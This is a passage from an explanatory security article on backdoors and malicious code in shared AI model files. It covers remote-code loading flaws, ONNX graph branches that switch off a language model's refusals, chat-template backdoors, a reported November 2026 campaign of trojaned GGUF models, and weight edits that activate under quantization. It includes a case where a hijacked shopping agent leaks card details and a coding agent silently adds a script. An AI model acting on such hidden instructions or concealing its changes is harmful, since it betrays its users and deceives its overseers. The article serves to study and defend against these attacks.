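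Safe mode is still worth having, since it blocks the easiest attack. People who already have the code for an architecture can avoid most of the problem by loading only the weights from a stranger's file.

### Python files in the repository

Keras stores custom code inside the model file. Hugging Face's libraries load it from separate Python files, which are at least easier to read. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing sites. Even if all of them were on Hugging Face, they would be only about 2% of its models.

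Some of those models are famous, though, including DeepSeek-R1, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Siddiq and colleagues use it to illustrate the mechanism, because its repository includes a Python file that defines its configuration. Researchers who invent a new kind of layer have a good reason to publish code with their weights, since other people would otherwise have to write it themselves before using the model.

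If a model's config.json refers to a class in one of the repository's Python files, the Transformers library has to import that file, which runs the code in it. Loading should stop with an error unless the trust_remote_code setting is on. When it is on, the code runs with the same privileges as any other program the user starts, so it can read the same files and passwords.

Users must accept or refuse all of a repository's code. Someone who wants a new type of layer can't allow its mathematical operations while blocking network connections. Siddiq and colleagues also read more than 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what running remote code implies. The fake models of autumn 2026 depended on users who had turned on the setting that allows remote code.

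Repository code could also change the model's answers. It defines how the weights turn an input into an output, so an attacker could add a condition to the code without changing the weights.

### When the setting was off

Leaving trust_remote_code off should protect users from all this, but in 2026 researchers found several ways it failed. In the first two, the library let the model's own configuration interfere with the check.

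NVD's *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, concerns a field in config.json that Transformers should have kept for internal use. An attacker could name a repository in that field, and the library would download and run code from it. The attack worked with the standard loading command, and the user saw no warning. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that Pluto Security found the flaw and told Hugging Face in February. A fix came out on March 4 in version 5.3.0, and Pluto published the details on June 4.

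NVD lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. According to Pluto, whose account is probably more accurate, the flaw appeared in version 4.56.0 and attackers could exploit it only on computers that also had the kernels add-on package. Pluto estimates that people downloaded the vulnerable versions 232 million times. The number of exposed machines must have been far smaller, since one machine can account for many downloads and not every machine had the add-on.

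The other flaw involved LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), Transformers loaded part of the model using the trust_remote_code value in the model's config.json instead of the user's setting. An attacker could therefore enable remote code without the victim's consent. Version 5.5.0 fixed this.

Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which runs models that generate images, video and audio, had a more basic problem. It checked for custom code while downloading the model but loaded the code in a later step. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces all the Diffusers flaws it describes to this separation. If the loading step received different code from what the download step had checked, that code would get past the setting.

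This happened in several ways:

- The library could take a model from one repository and its custom code from another, but it looked for custom code only in the first. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes this and two related cases in which the model was already in a folder on the user's computer. There was then nothing to download, so the check never ran.
- The two steps used different rules to decide whether a repository contained custom code. Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* describes a file that the library ran without the user's consent for this reason.
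- The library fetched the configuration, checked it, and then fetched everything else in a separate request. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) covers the case where the repository changes in between. In Zaban and Shani's tests the gap was about 0.3 seconds, so an attacker could not count on catching any particular download but might occasionally catch one from a popular repository.

The cases with local folders are the most awkward, because a cautious organization might well download a model to examine it before use, and that precaution removed the automatic check.

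Diffusers 0.38.0 moved the check to the one function that loads all custom code, so the check now happens where the code would run. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports that this version was released on May 1 and that the library is downloaded roughly seven million times a month. Zaban and Shani published their account almost three months later, on July 27, which gave users time to update.

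They also reported a related flaw in Transformers that affects people who do turn the setting on. In some cases the library fetched the Python file again after the user had agreed, and took a newer version if there was one. The user could therefore read and approve harmless code and then run different code. The library prints a warning when this happens but runs the code anyway. Zaban and Shani say that Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem.

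CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a smaller flaw. Versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of the library saved one kind of repository file to the user's disk before asking for consent. If the user refused, the library did not run the file but left it on disk, where software that reused the same folder might later load it. CERT/CC knew of no patch when it published the note on September 1.

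None of these advisories mentions a real attack that used the flaws. The practical advice is to keep both libraries up to date and leave the setting off. When a model needs custom code, specifying an exact commit also helps, because several of the problems arise only if the repository can change between requests.

### A condition inside the graph

A computation graph can change a model's behavior without any Python code. An ONNX file lists operations, such as addition and multiplication, and records which later operations use each result. A separate program, such as ONNX Runtime, carries out the operations.

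Some graph formats, such as TensorFlow's SavedModel, also allow operations that reach outside the model. TorchScript, an older PyTorch format for running models without Python, stores a program alongside the weights and deserves similar caution. Isolating the computer limits what such operations can do, but it doesn't protect against a graph that only does arithmetic and changes that arithmetic when a trigger is present.

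*DeepPayload* (2021), which predates most of the current concern about model files, describes a small module made of seven basic operators. The module takes a condition x and two results, a and b, and outputs a if x is greater than 0.5 and b otherwise. Neural networks don't normally contain explicit rules like this. They learn many small tendencies spread over their weights, and an abrupt switch is difficult to train because training adjusts the weights gradually. An attacker avoids this difficulty by adding the switch after training.

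Researchers call such an addition a malicious subgraph. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* mentions an early case called TrojanNet, which hid a second classifier inside a network and activated it with a tiny pattern of pixels. The survey also covers backdoors that an attacker adds while converting a model to a format such as ONNX. Reviewing the model's source code won't reveal these backdoors, because the source code doesn't contain them.

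### HiddenLayer's test on an image classifier

HiddenLayer calls its version of the technique ShadowLogic. *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) tested how well it survives fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Companies often fine-tune a downloaded model for their own purposes, which can weaken a backdoor trained into the weights.

Their model was a small image classifier that decided whether a security camera's picture contained a person. It had about 2.2 million weights, some 600 times fewer than the small Llama model described at the start. The trigger was a red square in the top left corner of the picture. The researchers asked ChatGPT to add the backdoor to the model's Python definition, then converted the result to ONNX and to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for running models quickly. The backdoor still worked in both formats.

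For comparison, they made a conventional backdoor by fine-tuning the original model. They put the red square on 30% of the training pictures that showed a person and labeled them as showing nobody. They then fine-tuned both backdoored models on clean pictures, as an unsuspecting customer might.

| Model | Correct on normal pictures | Attacker's answer on pictures with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.8% | 36.2% |
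| Graph backdoor | 76.8% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuned backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

The unmodified model, which has no backdoor, gave the attacker's answer on 36.2% of the pictures with the square, presumably because it often overlooks people anyway. After clean fine-tuning, the model with the conventional backdoor did so at about the same rate, 35.7%, so as far as this test can show, the backdoor had disappeared. Ring and Divyanshu make a weaker claim than their figures support, writing that fine-tuning more than halved the backdoor's effect.

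The graph backdoor reaches 100% because of its design. The model computes its normal answer, and the added branch checks for the square. If the square is there, the graph outputs a fixed answer instead. Otherwise it outputs the normal answer, so accuracy on normal pictures is the same as before.

Fine-tuning was unlikely to remove the added branch, because training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. The branch has no trained weights to adjust, and clean pictures don't contain the square, so the branch never causes an error to correct.

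The comparison is weaker evidence about which attack is more dangerous, because the conventional backdoor was poor. It lowered the model's accuracy by nine percentage points, which a customer might well notice, and it worked on only three quarters of the pictures. A more careful attacker could probably do better on both. Ring and Divyanshu tested one small model with one trigger and report no repeated runs. They also work for a company that sells a scanner for these backdoors, and their article ends by recommending it.

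A customer who fine-tunes the model may not be using the altered graph. ONNX is mainly a format for finished models, and people who want to train a model further usually load its weights into their library's own version of the architecture, which would leave out the added branch. The branch survives if the customer uses the attacker's definition of the architecture, for example by accepting Python files from the attacker's repository. It also survives if the customer runs the ONNX file as it is, but in that case it doesn't need to resist fine-tuning.

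### The same technique in language models

In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) applied the technique to two small language models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and the 3-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2, to make a hidden phrase in the prompt switch off the model's refusals. The unmodified models complied with none of the harmful requests used in the test, which came from a public collection called AdvBench. With the backdoor, the attack succeeded on 62% of requests for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama 3.2.

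The altered models took about 1.2% longer to answer, or 5 milliseconds on a baseline of 400, which no user would notice. Schulz and colleagues say that ordinary answers looked the same as before, but they give no benchmark scores to support this. They did not test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning in a language model, but they consider this plausible because of the result with the image classifier.

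The paper's full title claims backdoors in "any whitebox LLM", meaning any language model whose files the attacker can edit. Tests on two small models can't establish that, although the method doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to them. The success rates are also well below the 100% in the image test. The branch added to the classifier only had to output a fixed answer, whereas a language model still has to write a coherent and harmful reply.

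A backdoor that turns off a model's refusals matters when somebody other than the attacker runs the model. A company might download the altered file, confirm that the model refuses dangerous requests, and offer it to the public, while the attacker knows how to turn the refusals off. An attacker who has the files of an open-weight model can get harmful answers from it in private without a backdoor.

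### What a check of the weights misses

Suppose the company takes the weights out of the altered ONNX file and compares them with the developer's. Every trained weight matches, because the attacker only added operations around them. The company still hasn't confirmed that the software will do the right calculations with those weights.

Schulz and colleagues conclude that ordinary checksums are ineffective against such changes. As with Sleepy Pickle, this is true only of a checksum that covers the weights but not the rest of the file. ONNX can also store the weights in a separate file, so a company that checks only that file, perhaps because it is by far the largest, would miss an edited graph. Schulz and colleagues therefore recommend hashing or signing the full graph as well as the weights.

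Updating the software doesn't prevent tampering with the computation graph either. Keras's developers could fix the gaps in safe mode because those gaps were bugs, but a graph with an added condition is a valid ONNX file, and ONNX Runtime handles it correctly. The format can't forbid conditions because many legitimate models use them.

A graph is much easier to examine than weights. In HiddenLayer's test, the original classifier's graph was a single path from input to output, and the company's diagram shows the backdoor as extra branches to one side, which an analyst could spot in minutes. A large language model's graph is far longer, and Schulz and colleagues also disguised their condition to resemble the model's normal operations, so inspecting the graph by eye or searching for one suspicious operator could fail.

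Comparing the graph with a trusted copy is more reliable because it reveals any addition, even a disguised one. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) proposed a similar check for training. An expert would check and sign the graph once, and software would compare the graph in use with the signed one at every training step. Schulz and colleagues suggest a public registry of digests for verified graphs, so that users could check a downloaded file without needing their own expert.

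However, legitimate tools also change graphs. Converters and optimizers merge or reorder operations to make a model faster, and each version has a different digest. A registry would therefore need an entry for each optimized version, or the user would have to start from the developer's graph and optimize it themselves. These tools can also introduce errors. Schulz and colleagues cite tests by Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) on more than 500 models, in which the ONNX Optimizer affected the accuracy of nearly 30% of the classification models.

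## Chat templates that change what the model reads

An attacker can also put a condition into the chat template, which takes a few lines of text and no knowledge of computation graphs. The template runs before the model and determines what the model reads, so an attacker can alter the model's input while leaving the weights and graph identical to the developer's. Attackers used this method on Hugging Face in November 2026, sixteen months after security researchers publicly warned about it.

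### From "Hi there!" to the model's input

When a user types "Hi there!" to Google's Gemma 4, the model's template puts a marker that opens a turn and the word "user" before the message, and a marker that closes the turn after it, according to NobodyWho. The template then opens another turn labeled "model", and the model continues the text, perhaps with "Hi there, how can I help you today?" Another model, LFM2, expects different markers around the same message.

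Many applications also supply a system message, which contains standing instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant". The template puts it before the user's message under its own label. Developers train chat models to treat system messages as authoritative, so a user can't easily override them.

The template can add its own system message. If it adds "Always answer in French", the model reads that instruction with the correct markers around it, and nothing in the text shows whether the application or the template supplied it. A chat window normally displays the user's message and the reply but not the full text the model reads, so a user who types "Hi there!" sees only that message and a reply in French.

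Filters against malicious instructions don't help much here because they usually check the user's message, or the web pages and emails that an application passes to the model, before the template adds its text.

### A template with a condition

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, give a formal description of the attack. A model package is a pair (θ, T), where θ stands for the weights and T for the template, which turns a conversation m into a text T(m). The attacker chooses a trigger phrase τ and an instruction π, and publishes the package (θ, T′) with an altered template:

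- T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ
- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The chat template inserts the instruction π as a system message, before any that the application supplies. The weights θ are the same in both packages.

Without the trigger, the model therefore reads exactly the same text as before. A backdoor trained into the weights may change ordinary answers slightly, as HiddenLayer's fine-tuned one did, but this template backdoor doesn't change them at all. The drawback for the attacker is that anyone who opens the template can read the condition, although it takes up fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

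GGUF files suit this attack well because users expect to get them from a third party rather than the developer. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. GGUF made up about 89.5% of the quantized models there. Packages in other formats also have chat templates, as Düzgün points out, but they keep them in a separate text file, which is easier to read than a field inside a multi-gigabyte file.

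### Wrong answers from unchanged weights

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions, using the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger. The trigger was an ordinary phrase that people might add to a question. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers.

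| Model | Correct with original template, no trigger | Correct with altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 91.6% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 92.2% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
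| Average of all eighteen | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The wrong answers sounded normal, so a reader who didn't already know the right ones would have had no reason to doubt them. One model named Sydney as the capital of Australia and gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States.

Larger Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models followed the hidden instruction more reliably than smaller ones. Fogel and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit, though they acknowledge they have shown only a correlation. The Qwen3 models don't fit the pattern very well, since they are newer than Qwen2.5 but the attack affected them much less.

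Using the trigger phrase with the original template, or the altered template without the trigger, changed accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average. By definition, the altered template should make no difference until the trigger appears. Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.8% instead of 96.0%. Fogel and colleagues attribute similar differences in a later test to variation between runs, which is a little odd because they also report that repeated runs on the same hardware gave identical outputs. The gap is far too small to affect the conclusion.

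In another test, the hidden instruction was to include a link the attacker chose. The models included it in about 90% of triggered replies when the link was visible, and in 81% when it was in a part of the reply that a web page would not display. They never included it without the trigger.

The researchers then repeated the tests for three of the models on four programs that run language models: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The results differed by less than 5% on average. All four execute the template before running the model, so changing programs gives no protection unless the new one ignores the template in the file.

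### Agents that can act

Checking a model's answer limits the damage if it is wrong, but an agent (a model that can use tools such as a browser or a command line) may act on a hidden instruction before anyone looks. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on two public benchmarks. AgentDojo tests whether an agent doing office, banking, messaging and travel tasks also carries out an attacker's goal. Agent Security Bench tests, among other things, whether an agent uses a tool that the attacker supplied.

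| Model | AgentDojo: attack succeeded with trigger | Agent Security Bench: without trigger | Agent Security Bench: with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

On AgentDojo, the attacker's goal was met in at most 0.8% of runs without the trigger. The paper reports 3,868 episodes for the whole experiment. This equals four conditions times 967 tasks (567 from AgentDojo and 400 from the other benchmark), so it appears to be the count for each model rather than the total for all three.

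Qwen3-8B was the hardest to hijack. It writes out its reasoning before it acts, and in about 46% of the failed AgentDojo attacks it reasoned only about the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction. In another 28% it ran out of space before it finished reasoning. Fogel and colleagues call this result an artifact, not a safety property, because the model rarely refused outright. They expect that a better-prepared instruction would close much of the gap, but didn't test that. Running out of space is clearly an accident, but keeping to the user's task seems closer to real resistance, even if nobody designed it, and is worth testing on newer reasoning models.

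The benchmarks come with defenses against malicious instructions in web pages, emails and tool descriptions. Most made little difference, as one would expect, since they don't apply to system messages. One defense reduced the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Two demonstrations used real agent software. In the first, a shopping agent running on an altered Qwen3-14B sent a customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. This happened in all four trials that reached the checkout and in none of the three that didn't. The card was fake and the shop was a mock-up. The trigger was text that appears during any checkout, so the user didn't have to type a special phrase. In the second, a programming agent added the researchers' script to a web application it was building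 and didn't mention it when explaining its changes. There were few trials, but they show that a trigger can depend on what the agent is doing and not only on how the user words a request.

### Why the hub's scanners passed the files

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered GGUF models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's scans, which include tools from Protect AI and JFrog, flagged none of them. Those tools check for known malware, unsafe deserialization and similar dangers, but an altered template contains only a condition and some English text.

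Some scanners do inspect templates, but they look for attacks on the host computer rather than changes to what the model reads. Templates are written in a small programming language called Jinja2, and a program that runs them carelessly can give them access to the rest of the computer. OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024) describes such a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a popular library for running GGUF models from Python. The library ran templates without a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks this access, so a crafted template could run an attacker's commands on the host. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

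Hugging Face searched more than 116,000 GGUF models for exploits of the chat template flaw and reported one dangerous file, which was the demonstration by the researcher who had found the flaw (*gguf chat template exploit analysis*, 2024). About 70 others looked suspicious but turned out to be harmless.

The mistake is easy to repeat. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the same flaw in one part of SGLang and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists SGLang versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

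A sandbox fixes flaws of this kind, because a template has no good reason to run commands on the computer. It does not stop a hidden instruction, because templates are meant to add text to the model's input. Software fully patched against CVE-2024-34359 will still run Fogel and colleagues' altered templates correctly, and the model will read the added text. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-GGUF-101*, a scanner rule for GGUF templates, concerns the first danger, a template that runs outside a sandbox.

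Hugging Face and LM Studio didn't regard hidden instructions as their problem. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, reports telling Hugging Face about them in June 2025. One complaint was that the website displayed only the template of the first GGUF file in a repository, so a careful user could read a clean template there and then download another file with an altered one. Hugging Face decided within a week that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would keep the point in mind for later designs. LM Studio, whose program for running local models loads templates automatically, answered that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

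### Five malicious models in November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the Malspark project. According to ThreatRoundup, the scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. It found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads between them by the next day.

The first account, Mir2k, had published two models that combined an altered template with a hidden Windows trojan of about 11 MB. The trojan was placed after the last tensor in the GGUF file. Software that loads the model ignores data there, because it reads only the tables at the start of the file and the tensors they locate. The safetensors library, by contrast, rejects a file with extra data at the end. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency.

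Loading the model didn't start the trojan, because no loader reads that part of the file. The attacker instead used the template to add a system message that made the model begin every reply with a command for the user to run. Anyone who pasted that command into a Windows command window would unpack the trojan from the model file and start it. The attack therefore depended on the user running the command, but people who run models at home often ask them for commands and paste in the answer.

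The other account, timdedid, had published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with no program inside. When a very common phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added a false system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. This works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. What the script did is unknown because Düzgün could not retrieve it. Fogel and colleagues had tested the same kind of attack with more specific triggers. A common trigger reaches more victims, but even a casual tester is likely to set it off.

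Hugging Face disabled all five repositories within days, in response to someone else's scan. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the site did so because they breached its content policy. However, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library on 29 November, with 173 downloads. Cornelißen checked that the copy's digest matched the file in Düzgün's report.

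### How much a count of five shows

Faisal reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. Someone who picks a well-known GGUF model is very unlikely to get a malicious one by chance. All five malicious repositories were advertised as "uncensored" or a similar variant, which narrows the risk further.

The count is much weaker evidence about how many altered templates exist, because it describes only one day. Mir2k had uploaded both models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and didn't change the templates until the 26th, so a template check a day earlier would have passed them. A check for data after the last tensor would still have caught them. The scan also couldn't cover private repositories, companies' internal collections or models that Hugging Face had already removed.

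Both accounts had also used instructions that stand out, since a harmless template would not need a command that starts a hidden program or a downloaded script. An instruction to recommend a certain product, or to get certain facts slightly wrong, would look much more like companies' legitimate customizations, so a search could easily miss it. The scan also cannot show whether a model's weights have been altered.

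An earlier search at the software company Splunk, described in Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, found no malicious templates. It covered about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026, which automatic sorting reduced to about 50 templates worth reading. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, counts around 2,600 models with distinct templates in the same month, so the sorting removed many templates before anyone read them. The increase from none in January to five in November suggests that attackers have only recently taken up the technique, but the two searches used different methods, and five is a very small number to infer a trend from.

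The number of downloads doesn't show how many victims there were, because most copies of the Mir2k models probably date from before the template change and contain the trojan without the instruction that starts it. Düzgün and Faisal treat 2,428 as the most users who could be affected. The maximum could be higher, because a whole company can use one downloaded file, and the download counter had reached 2,807 by 28 November. Cornelißen notes that the number of infected computers is unknown.

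### Comparing, displaying and rebuilding

Unlike altered weights, an altered template is readable, so the most direct remedy is to compare it with the developer's. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their digests and displays any lines that differ. The list of changes makes it easy to spot a block of ten added lines that a reader could easily overlook in a long template.

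Fogel and colleagues doubt that this would work on a whole hub, because many companies change templates for good reasons and each change would raise an alarm. Hodgkinson did find many differences between the templates inside GGUF files and those that repositories displayed, and nearly all had innocent explanations. The objection matters less to an organization about to deploy one model, because it has only one comparison to make and someone can read every changed line.

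A hub could help by displaying every file's template, marking where it differs from the original developer's, and telling users when it changes. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 repositories, an average of nearly 60 repositories per template, so reviewers could approve the common ones once and concentrate on new ones. Fogel proposed a list of approved templates in 2025. Such a list should cause less trouble than the approved lists for pickle, because the hub would only need to match whole templates, not judge their parts.

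Another proposal is to search templates automatically for the typical structure of a backdoor, in which a test for a particular phrase in the user's message is followed by an added system instruction. Fogel and colleagues think this would have caught the altered files in their own demonstrations, but they concede that an attacker who expects the search could disguise the structure.

Banning conditions from templates altogether would break too much, because templates need them to describe tools to the model and to handle images or reasoning. Templates can also make a model safer. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that mark the user's text as untrusted, and combined them with a cautious system message. Across seven models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 61% to 73%, and the models refused almost no harmless ones. The size of the gain is uncertain because they tested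 only one model per family on one set of harmful requests.

Users can also give the program a separate, reviewed template instead of relying on the one in the file. ThreatRoundup recommends this, and llama.cpp allows it. The embedded template then has no effect, however well an attacker has disguised it. Users still need to get the replacement from a trustworthy source, ideally the developer's own repository.

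A replacement template doesn't change the file itself, so any program after the last tensor remains there. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, rebuilds the file with a clean template and without the extra data, and copies the weights unchanged. Cornelißen hadn't tested the tool, which had been public for only two days, and advised people to read its code and run it in isolation. Programs that load GGUF files could also refuse files with unexplained data at the end.

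The rebuilt file no longer matches the publisher's digest, so the user needs to check the original before rebuilding and record a new digest afterwards. A developer's signature over the whole package, including the template, would make many of these comparisons unnecessary, but it wouldn't cover a volunteer's conversion. Rebuilding also preserves the weights exactly, so any changes an attacker has made to them will remain in the new file.

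## Altered weights in a valid file

An attacker can still change the weights in a file that has a safe format, a clean template and an unmodified architecture. Memory faults can also change weights after loading, but here the change is in the file.

### One false fact

In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from EleutherAI with about six billion weights, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI (Huynh and Hardouin, *PoisonGPT*).

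The false name was the less worrying part of the demonstration, because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the real name, so the trick relies on users misreading or mistyping it. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the page warned that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but it did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository because Mithril had publicly admitted that the model was malicious.

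Huynh and Hardouin tested whether a hub could catch such a model by running benchmarks before accepting it. They ran the original and edited models on the ToxiGen benchmark, and accuracy differed by only 0.1%. ToxiGen concerns hateful statements about groups of people, so it would not be expected to cover the moon landing. A broader benchmark would probably have missed the edit too, unless it happened to include a question about the landing, because no benchmark can cover every fact. ToxiGen is the only benchmark they report, which is thin support for their claim that the model's other facts stayed the same. Mithril was also preparing a product for proving where a model came from.

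### How the edit works

Mithril used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to study where language models store facts. Trail of Bits later used a modified version in Sleepy Pickle.

ROME treats one weight matrix W in the middle of the model as a memory. When the model reads a subject, such as "first man who landed on the moon", this part of the model receives a list of numbers k, called the key. Multiplying k by W gives another list, the value, which later layers turn into "Neil Armstrong". ROME works out a value v that would lead to "Yuri Gagarin" instead, and adds a correction to the matrix:

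W′ = W + abᵀ, chosen so that W′k ≈ v

Here a is a column of numbers and bᵀ is a row. Their product has the same dimensions as W, but each of its rows is a multiple of bᵀ, which is what "rank one" means. For another subject with key k₂, the output changes by a(bᵀk₂). ROME chooses b to make bᵀk₂ small for most other subjects, so the model's memory of them hardly changes.

The method edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. In Meng and colleagues' example, a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle". Mithril's model might therefore have answered correctly if asked what Neil Armstrong was famous for.

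Anyone who has the original weights can find a ROME edit by subtracting one set of weights from the other. The difference is zero except in one matrix, where it has rank one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this rank-one pattern to identify the edited layer, and examines how the edit makes the rows of the matrix more or less alike. Other kinds of tampering need not leave this pattern. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, used a different method to plant a backdoor in Microsoft's Phi-2, changing only about 0.0002% of the model's 2.78 billion weights, or roughly 5,600 numbers. On eight test prompts without the trigger, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position, though eight prompts is a very small test.

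### A model that changes when quantized

Comparing a quantized model with its full-precision original doesn't help if an attacker prepared the original. The attacker can exploit the way quantization rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. If those values include 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, weights of 0.46 and 0.54 both become 0.5, and the quantized file no longer shows the original weight. Many full-precision models therefore round to the same quantized model, and some may behave differently from it. An attacker can look for a full-precision model that behaves well but rounds to one that behaves badly.

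Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that this works for language models. They altered five small models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, to misbehave under three simple quantization methods that users often apply themselves. One was StarCoder-3B, which writes code. An automatic checker found no security flaws in 70.5% of the original model's answers to a set of programming tasks. For the altered version, the figure was 82.6% at full precision and between 2.8% and 7.2% when quantized. Someone choosing a model by its published full-precision score would have preferred the altered one.

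GGUF files mostly use more complicated methods that adjust the rounding to each block of weights, which made the earlier attack impractical. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) introduces an attack that works against these methods and tests it on nine GGUF quantization types. The table gives results for Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit type.

| Behavior | Model | Original, full precision | Altered, full precision | Altered, quantized |
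|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code with no detected flaw | Llama 3.1, 8B | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Refuses harmless requests | Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Mentions McDonald's | Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Gives in to harmful requests | Llama 3.2, 1B | 20.0% | 4.3% | 92.0% |
| Gives in to harmful requests | Llama 3.2, 3B | 10.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Gives in to harmful requests | Qwen2.5, 3B | 6.0% | 8.0% | 93.7% |

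Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Llama 3.1 model with the coding attack scored 65.7% at full precision and 64.6% when quantized, compared with 65.9% for the original. An attacker doesn't need to know which GGUF type people will choose. A single altered model aimed at all nine types wrote flawless code in only 11% to 44% of cases, depending on the type.

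The attack worked less well with two other quantization methods, HQQ and GPTQ. It still made a small Qwen model write insecure code, but the advertising attack had almost no effect, with McDonald's appearing in about 1% of replies. The largest model in either study had 8 billion weights. Others have continued the work, and *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) assumes the same kind of attacker.

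The GGUF version of the attack can work even when the person who quantizes the model is honest. The attacker publishes a full-precision model and waits for a volunteer to convert it. A faithful conversion produces the bad file, and anyone who repeats the conversion gets the same result.

A simple remedy is to test the quantized file. The bad behavior in these experiments needs no trigger phrase, so ordinary tests for that behavior reveal it.

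Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them also works, because it pushes many of them to a different permitted value. With the right amount, the share of flawless code from the quantized Phi-2 rose from 18.5% to 97.5%, and the model's coding ability did not suffer. Ten times as much noise ruined the model. The right amount also varies by model, and in the 2025 study Qwen2.5 3B needed about ten times as much as Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody yet knows how to choose the amount in advance, so whoever quantizes a model would have to find it by trial and error.

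### Malware stored in the numbers

Weights can also hide data unrelated to the model. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) put 36.9 MB of malware into AlexNet, a 178 MB image classifier, and reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, did not flag the altered file.

Many models store their weights more precisely than they need to, which leaves room to hide data in them. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) overwrote the least significant bits of all the weights in various layers and could store a lot of data in every model it tested. Quantization discards most of those bits, so quantized models should have much less room, and quantizing a model would normally destroy a program hidden in its weights.

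Malware hidden this way can't start itself, because the loader treats it as numbers to multiply by. Another program has to collect the right bytes, reassemble them and run them, and an attacker who can already run such a program on the victim's computer doesn't need the model to break in. The model is useful mainly for getting a large file past a scanner. The survey *Stegomalware* (2021) describes designs in which a certain output from the model is the signal to install the malware, but software around the model still has to act on the signal. The trojan in the GGUF files of November 2026 had the same limitation, although it came after the tensors rather than inside them.

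### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

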